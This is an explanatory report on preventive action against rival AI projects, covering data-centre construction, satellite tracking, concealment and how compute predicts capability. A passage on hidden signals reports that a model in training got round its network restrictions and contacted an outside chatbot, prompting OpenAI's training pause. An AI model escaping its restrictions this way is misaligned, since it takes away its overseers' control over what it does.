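# Preemptive action against rivals' AI projects while they are still being built

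## Preventive and preemptive action, and how an AI system is built

Preemptive action against an AI project, in the everyday sense of the phrase, means acting to slow, damage or stop a rival's project before it produces a capability that the acting state fears. This is possible because the largest projects take years and start with very large buildings. In October 2023, for example, crews began clearing land at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for a data centre, a complex that houses specialised chips for training and running AI models. The chips there belong to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The first building went into operation in June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in that research group's database of AI sites, projects a fifth building in early 2028 and a total cost by then of about $13.3 billion.

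An official in Washington who believed in 2023 that this campus would eventually give China a dangerous lead had twenty months to act between the start of construction and the first computation. Nothing on the site could have hurt anyone during that time. Should the US government have intervened, and if so, how?

The mildest option is to stop selling the rival chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that shipping three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government can also build faster at home, or plan to steal the rival's AI once it is built. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to do this if China is first to artificial general intelligence (AGI),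 roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI. The most violent options are cyberattacks, sabotage, the assassination of researchers, and missile strikes on data centres, chip factories or power supplies. Karl Mueller discusses these means in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

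### Striking first, or fighting sooner

Export controls and faster building at home are forms of competition, however hostile, but sabotage, cyberattack and bombing are uses of force. Strategists distinguish preemptive attacks, which respond to an attack the state believes is imminent, from preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), an earlier RAND Corporation study, traces the difference to motive. A state preempts because it wants to strike first rather than second, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. It attacks preventively because it wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the military balance is about to shift against it. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

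*Striking First* treats preemption and prevention as two ends of a continuum, but they require an attacker to know different things. In both cases, the decision depends on how certain the enemy's attack is if one waits and how much better off one would be for moving first. A government that fears an attack next week needs information that already exists, in an order or a deployment plan, and good spies might find it. If it fears a capability five years off, it needs to know things that nobody has settled yet, including the rival's own leaders. *Striking First* describes this intelligence problem as one of prediction. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as in 2003, when the invaders of Iraq found neither a large arsenal of chemical and biological weapons nor a substantial nuclear programme. International law also accepts truly preemptive attacks but usually forbids preventive ones.

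Action against an unfinished AI project is almost entirely preventive rather than preemptive. Before a half-built data centre or a half-trained model can do harm, the builders have to finish, the training has to work, someone has to turn the result into a weapon or some other source of power, and a government has to decide to use it. Mueller, writing in 2025, expected AGI no earlier than the 2030s and assumed that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. That timetable may well prove too slow, but even on a much faster one, several steps would remain between construction and an imminent attack.

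Striking first would be preemption if a rival had finished an AI system and was ready to launch a crippling cyberattack with it, though the project would then no longer be under construction. A state that learned of a coming raid on its data centres could also act preemptively by attacking the raiders before they left.

Some attacks on AI sites are unrelated to future AI. On 3 April 2026, during a war, a general of Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners were still building. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* describes satellite pictures of the construction site and a threat against power plants and technology companies with American shareholders. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), the Guards had already struck commercial data centres. The general was threatening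 wartime retaliation against a valuable American-linked target, and the threat did not depend on what models the campus might one day train. It is therefore poor evidence about preventive attack, though it does show that data centres make tempting targets.

### From chips to release

A leading AI system passes through six stages. Its developer obtains chips, builds and powers a site, pretrains a model, post-trains it, uses it internally and usually releases it. The stages overlap, and a developer with several sites can train a model at one while still building another.

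The early stages exist to supply compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. This amount depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run together. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, or about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed for 100 days, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. A real training run would get fewer operations from the same chips because each is idle part of the time, until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

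Chips are the largest expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. The wait for chips depends on supply and export rules, so a single estimate would not be very useful. Chinese developers have begun to work around the shortage with domestic hardware. According to AI Central's *A week of new models*, DeepSeek trained its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, on Huawei and Cambricon chips. Its earlier R1 model ran on Nvidia chips.

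The site usually takes one to three years to build, and outsiders can see more of this stage than of any later one. Quartz (2026) gives 18 to 36 months for a very large data centre. Among the American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for around a million American homes, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the low figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing the racks of chips and connecting them. Getting electricity to the site can take longer than constructing the building. Quartz reports an average wait of 128 weeks for large transformers and five to ten years for new transmission lines.

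Once enough chips are running, the developer can start pretraining, a stage lasting weeks or months in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Epoch AI, using data on 38 leading language models, found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and training methods keep improving and a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one still training. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

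Pretraining leaves a model with broad knowledge that is hard to put to use. Post-training, the later stages that shape its skills and behaviour, can make it much more capable. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first model since GPT-4.5 to start from a new pretraining run. AI Central reports that every version in between came from further post-training of the same base. A rival who counted only the big pretraining runs would have missed those versions.

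An AI system can be released soon after pretraining ends. The April edition of AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished pretraining in late March, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) records its release on 23 April. If both dates are right, post-training and testing took about a month. The March date is less certain because it does not come from any published record of the run, and pretraining may have ended earlier.

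Parts of the capability appear during training, but the company's staff first have a working system to use when training ends. Internal deployment, the use of a finished model by the organisation that built it, then commonly lasts weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's staff could use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says that when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it judged the model's cybersecurity skills too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back from February to June, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.

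Such gaps may grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but companies have a clear incentive to keep these models to themselves, since releasing one shares its advantage with competitors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their best models to automate their own research.

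Public release has become gradual. *The AI Landscape* (AI Central, July 2026) reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to about twenty organisations vetted by the US government, with broad access due weeks later. But a rival government that wants to prevent a capability from existing has to act well before release, during construction or training, when the capability is still a forecast. Once trained, a model is a set of files, and destroying the building where it was trained does not delete copies held elsewhere.

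### Why a rival's lead might look dangerous

The case for drastic action rests on AGI, since few governments would risk a war over a better chatbot. Definitions of AGI vary, but Kreps and colleagues found that most of their contributors had in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. Mueller adds that the system must be able to improve itself without human help. Much of the fear depends on this condition, because if AI does the research that produces better AI, a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing. There is already some sign of this. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and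 its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

At the far end of this reasoning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts have said AGI could bring:

- military and cyber power against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike
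- economic growth fast enough to transform the balance of power
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system

A leader who believed in even one of these could see a rival's construction site as a threat to the state's survival. The worry extends beyond strategists. When Amodei announced a delay to his own company's next model, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

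Other analysts doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, because a disarming first strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right and nobody can rehearse it. CNAS holds that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable. It also finds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat AGI as its guiding aim. Mueller thinks the risk of attack depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on who is right.

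In late 2026 no state has anything close to a decisive lead in models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174, according to figures reproduced by Globaia. Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best closed models led the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, by an average of four months. The gap in hardware is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most large sites also take longer to build than the American lead in models, and GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4. A campus started today will therefore probably train models several generations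 beyond any that now exist.

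## What outsiders can see of an unfinished AI project

An AI project leaves traces before construction starts. In the United States, a builder has to apply for building, water and air-quality permits, and many local governments post the documents online. The air permit is often the most useful, because a data centre keeps diesel generators for power cuts and the application lists their number and size. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators announce large new customers. Builders have to order big transformers more than two years ahead, so a rival who could read a supplier's order book might get the earliest warning. A company that recruits technicians in a small town is probably about to open a site there, but a rival can learn very little from the hiring about what the chips will do.

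Construction comes next, and anyone who buys satellite pictures can follow it.

### How Epoch AI tracks data centres

Epoch AI combines these sources in a public database. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model that also relies on satellite pictures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Intelligence agencies presumably see more than either, since they have their own satellites and can intercept messages.

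Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a press release, a newspaper or a social media post. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts then search satellite pictures of the area for a large building with cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation beside or on top of it. The cooling units look like boxes with fans from above. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but analysts need commercial pictures with 30 centimetres or less to a pixel to count fans.

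The fans are worth counting because the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which the cooling equipment has to carry away. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. The analysts then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

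The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power needed for one chip and its share of the server. Multiplying that number by the speed of each chip gives the site's computing capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated that these provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

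Other estimates, such as those from Epoch AI's model of cooling capacity, are much rougher. In theory, the true capacity could be double or half the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they were between 77% and 118% of those figures, though it had tuned the model partly on the same data. It thinks four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity. Its analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

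The type of chip is another source of error. Epoch AI's figures imply that a megawatt at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia chips, provides about 2.6 times as much computing power as a megawatt at Huawei's Horinger campus. Pictures of a building's roof don't show which chips are inside, so the analysts usually infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI largely leaves out sites that opened before 2024, looks for the biggest sites first, and misses many data centres under 100 megawatts. It lists a planned site only after construction starts, so the database covers only the next two or three years.

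### Abilene, from cleared land to 824 megawatts

The Abilene campus is the first of OpenAI's Stargate sites. The infrastructure company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and all three companies hid little about the project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the dates below.

| Date | What outsiders saw, read or inferred | IT power running |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Crews begin clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 MW |
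| 28 June 2025 | Chillers stand beside Building 1; OpenAI says the first Nvidia racks arrived that month | 0 MW |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars parked in neat rows; Crusoe says days later that the first phase is live | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | A Texas state filing gives this completion date for Building 2, and January pictures agree | 206 MW |
| 24 March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look finished, but few cars are there | 206 MW |
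| 23 May 2026 | Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 are running | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six buildings | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 7 and 8 are running, going by the pace of Building 3 | 824 MW |

The first building took 16 months to build, and the whole campus took 29. A foreign government with commercial images could have known in mid-2024 that something large was being built. Estimates of its size were also fairly good. Six sources put the total power of one building, including cooling, between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

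Outsiders found it harder to tell when the chips were running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were operating, with a total power of 0.6 gigawatts. Then a post by Oracle implied that only two were, and on 23 April Epoch AI halved its figure. The other two buildings had looked complete from above for a month. A government that relied on overhead images would have thought OpenAI had twice as much computing capacity at the site as it did.

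Plans also change after construction starts. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Five of the other six Stargate sites in the United States broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026 and should be complete in late 2028. A rival therefore has about three years' notice of the buildings but can be much less sure who will use them.

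### Chinese sites

Public trackers can follow far fewer sites in China than elsewhere. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that three of the 86 sites Epoch AI covered in September 2026 were Chinese, and attributes the low count to the limits of what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building.

Epoch AI judged progress at the Horinger campus partly from small details in satellite pictures. Moving fan blades leave coloured smears in the pictures, and working cooling towers give off vapour. In March 2026 Building 4's towers were in place but gave off no vapour, and a crane still stood overhead, so Epoch AI did not count the building as running until May. For Building 2, it used a September notice from the local government that construction had passed its completion check, and added three months for installing servers. One unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could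 eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI checked its cooling estimate for Horinger. Four buildings had about 286 megawatts of cooling, compared with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. These figures are fairly consistent on power, but they are much weaker evidence for the number of chips, which Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales.

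Unnamed sources told Bloomberg about DeepSeek's planned data centre at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. They described a site of roughly one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. TechNode (2026) adds that the company wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips there for inference, which means running finished models for users, and currently has no plans to train on them. These reports gave outsiders more than a year's notice and covered the chips' intended use, which satellite images could not have shown. But outsiders cannot check the sources, and DeepSeek could change its mind once the chips are in place.

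Even a detailed leak can be hard to judge. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* had to use technical papers and supply-chain data to check a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing and training.

Estimates of China's total computing power are even less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and the computers abroad that Chinese firms rent, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the work the chips have to do and reached almost the same number.

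The match is less reassuring than it looks because the second method depends on a rough assumption. It divides a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents by the share of all Chinese chips assumed to be busy at any moment, which it sets at 20%. The article considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. It also allots only 128,000 H100-equivalents to training, less than 5% of the total, so a rival could count every chip in China and still know little about the computing that produces new models. The count would also miss computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

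### What stays hidden

Training and inference can use the same chips in the same building, so a photograph of a working site does not show which is happening. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site either, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, often on secret terms. New algorithms leave even less to photograph. Post-training usually needs no new building, because the developer already has the starting model and the chips.

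The public learned of OpenAI's wider training pause around 25 September 2026, from the company's own statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training had got round its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training of its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

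OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, an outsider who followed the news would have thought that OpenAI's strongest models were still on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts.

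Epoch AI's timeline for Abilene does not show the pause, but its analysts were tracking construction and had no reason to look for one. Close surveillance probably would not have detected it either, because chips that stop training can be switched to other work. An earlier two-week pause that summer also became public through OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

OpenAI chose to publish all of this because the pauses concerned safety. For the same reason, in July it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described a model that staff had used internally on long tasks until new kinds of failure led the company to suspend access. A company protecting a breakthrough would have had good reason to keep quiet, and a military laboratory would have had even more reason.

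Rivals have most reason to fear accelerating research, and they can't see it from outside the building. Even outsiders whom a company lets in may not be able to pass on what they find. In November 2026, METR relied on internal data to find that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The public can read METR's conclusion, but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR also concluded that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so a foreign analyst who relied on that report in September would have thought progress slower than it was.

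### Hiding a data centre, or spreading one out

Epoch AI finds most sites through news and announcements, so its record is better evidence about builders who do not mind being found than about a state that wants secrecy. Such a state would still have to bring in hundreds of megawatts of electricity and get rid of the heat. Some designs show little of this from above. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less workable as developers pack more power into each building. For now, it is unsafe to assume that every large site is visible, though a government searching for a hidden site the size of Abilene seems likely to find it.

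Smaller sites are easier to miss. A developer would need at least nine sites of under 100 megawatts each to match Abilene's 824 megawatts. With chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, matching Abilene's computing capacity would take about 2.1 gigawatts and at least 22 such sites. Each site might pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, and a rival who found several would still have to work out that they belonged to one project.

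Dispersal makes training harder, because the chips have to exchange results throughout a run and distance slows the exchange. Sites with very good connections can still train a model together. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. China has since built a network that links 40 cities over 1,243 miles and is said to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* by Introl, a data-centre contractor. The 98% is a claim about the network, not a result from training a leading model on it. There is good evidence that a developer can spread a run over a few large campuses, which satellites would find anyway, but much weaker evidence that dozens of small sites could train a leading model.

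### Which signals come first, and which can be trusted

The rough lead times for the physical signals come from Abilene and Horinger. The judgements about hiding and faking are less certain and assume a builder with the resources of a large state.

| Signal | Warning before the chips run | Can the builder hide it? | Can the builder fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power orders and permits | Two years or more | With difficulty in the United States, more easily elsewhere | Easily |
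| Land clearing and buildings | 16 to 20 months for the first building | Hardly, at a large site | At a high cost |
| Leaks about plans | Sometimes more than a year | Often | Easily |
| Cooling, generators and substations | Three months or more | With difficulty | At a high cost |
| Chip deliveries | About three months | Often, through smuggling or renting abroad | With some effort |
| Vapour, moving fans and heat | None | With difficulty | With difficulty |
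| Training runs, new algorithms and internal use | None | Usually | Easily, by announcement |

A well-placed spy might report a planned run months ahead, which could move the last row up the table. But the spy could also be deceived, and a government could seldom check the report against pictures.

A government that wanted to look stronger than it was could build a convincing data centre campus without chips for about a third of the full price. In Epoch AI's current cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $12 billion goes on land, construction and utilities and the rest on servers and networks. Vapour over a cooling tower is better evidence of chips than the buildings are, because something inside has to produce the heat. But by the time the vapour appears, the chips are already running, and a training run may need only weeks or months to finish.

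## How well computing power predicts capability

A rival that has measured the computing power of a data center campus must still estimate how much of it will go into training a single model, how well that training will teach the model to predict text, and what the model will then be able to do in a laboratory, an economy or a war. Researchers understand the link between training and prediction quite well, at least for models they train themselves. The other two estimates are much harder.

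### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average over many tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30.

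In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

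N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the penalties for a finite model and finite data, and the exponents a and b set how fast those penalties shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

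DeepMind trained its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, each grows about 3.2-fold and the loss falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86, a drop of less than 4%. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.05.

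In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's plots and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly and that its margins of error were implausibly narrow. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37), the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07.

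Such small differences in loss can mean large differences in capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's, which were measured on different text.

### From chips to training compute

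A campus limits the size of a training run, but developers often stay far below the limit. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. The figures come from Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, who disclosed them in December.

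Outsiders have tended to guess higher. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations, which he inferred from the company's total supply of computing. He may be right, since Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all. But applying the same reasoning to every Claude model would have produced estimates at least ten times too high for most of them.

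One reason for the gap is that training competes for chips with a company's other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up around half of them for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed chips to run experiments and serve users. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first such fall in the GPT series, even though OpenAI kept adding chips.

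The timing of training runs is just as uncertain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August 2026. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin.

### From compute to loss

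The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, by fitting a curve to smaller models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very close. A similar forecast worked for part of a programming test. These results are strong evidence for scaling laws, but OpenAI had trained the smaller models itself, using the same methods as for GPT-4. A foreign analyst would have to guess both the developer's methods and how much they had improved since its last model.

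Language model algorithms improve quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to an eighth over two years, which is roughly the time it takes to build a data center campus. It would fall to about a third if halving took 14 months, and to about a twenty-eighth if it took 5.

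The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how far improved methods alone can speed up training. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain made in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Some of these methods may not carry over to large models.

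DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, surprised many people because it performed well after training with relatively little computing power. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours, on chips with faster connections, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. The chips for V3 would have drawn roughly 3 megawatts, so a rival looking for hundred-megawatt campuses would have missed the training run.

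Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was less surprising than it seemed. He said it came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. If he was right, an analyst who had followed the research could have expected someone to train a model like V3. It would still have been very hard to predict that DeepSeek would do it, and with so few chips.

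Training can also go wrong, so a developer with enough chips may still get a worse model than the scaling law predicts, or get it late. Dwarkesh's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* gives a second-hand account of a rounding error that slowed GPT-4's early training. The chips were reportedly adding up a very large number of small corrections in a number format too coarse to register them.

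### The acceleration of 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models fell slowly for years, then began to fall quickly. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data on OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

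Scaling laws don't predict this curve. Under Hoffmann's formula, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so the curve should flatten unless compute grows much faster or methods improve. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model. Without those figures, outsiders can't separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods.

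Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, and another worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. The test set is also small. However, Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, dividing the text the same way, and got a loss of 0.819, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876 and close to that of GPT-5.6's base model. This makes it less likely that the pattern is purely an artefact. The speed of the fall is less certain, because the steeper line is based on only the handful of models since February.

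### From loss to useful abilities

Loss is a measure of the model that comes out of pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that it can forecast a model's strength at that point but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The difference is large. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

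| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was a disappointing result for the view that bigger training runs produce much more capable models. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, The Information reported during the model's development, when it was called Orion, that it had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The extra compute did lower the loss, and GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, but o1 had already scored higher without any improvement in loss. A rival alarmed by the chips used to train GPT-4.5 would have been watching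 the weaker of OpenAI's two lines of work.

The gains of o1 and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, which trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them, the result rose to 93%, a further gain that came entirely from computing at the time of use.

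DeepSeek did the same within weeks of releasing V3, using reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, about level with o1, compared with 39.2% for V3. According to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* (2025), the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. An earlier survey of other techniques, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), estimated that most of the improvements it studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

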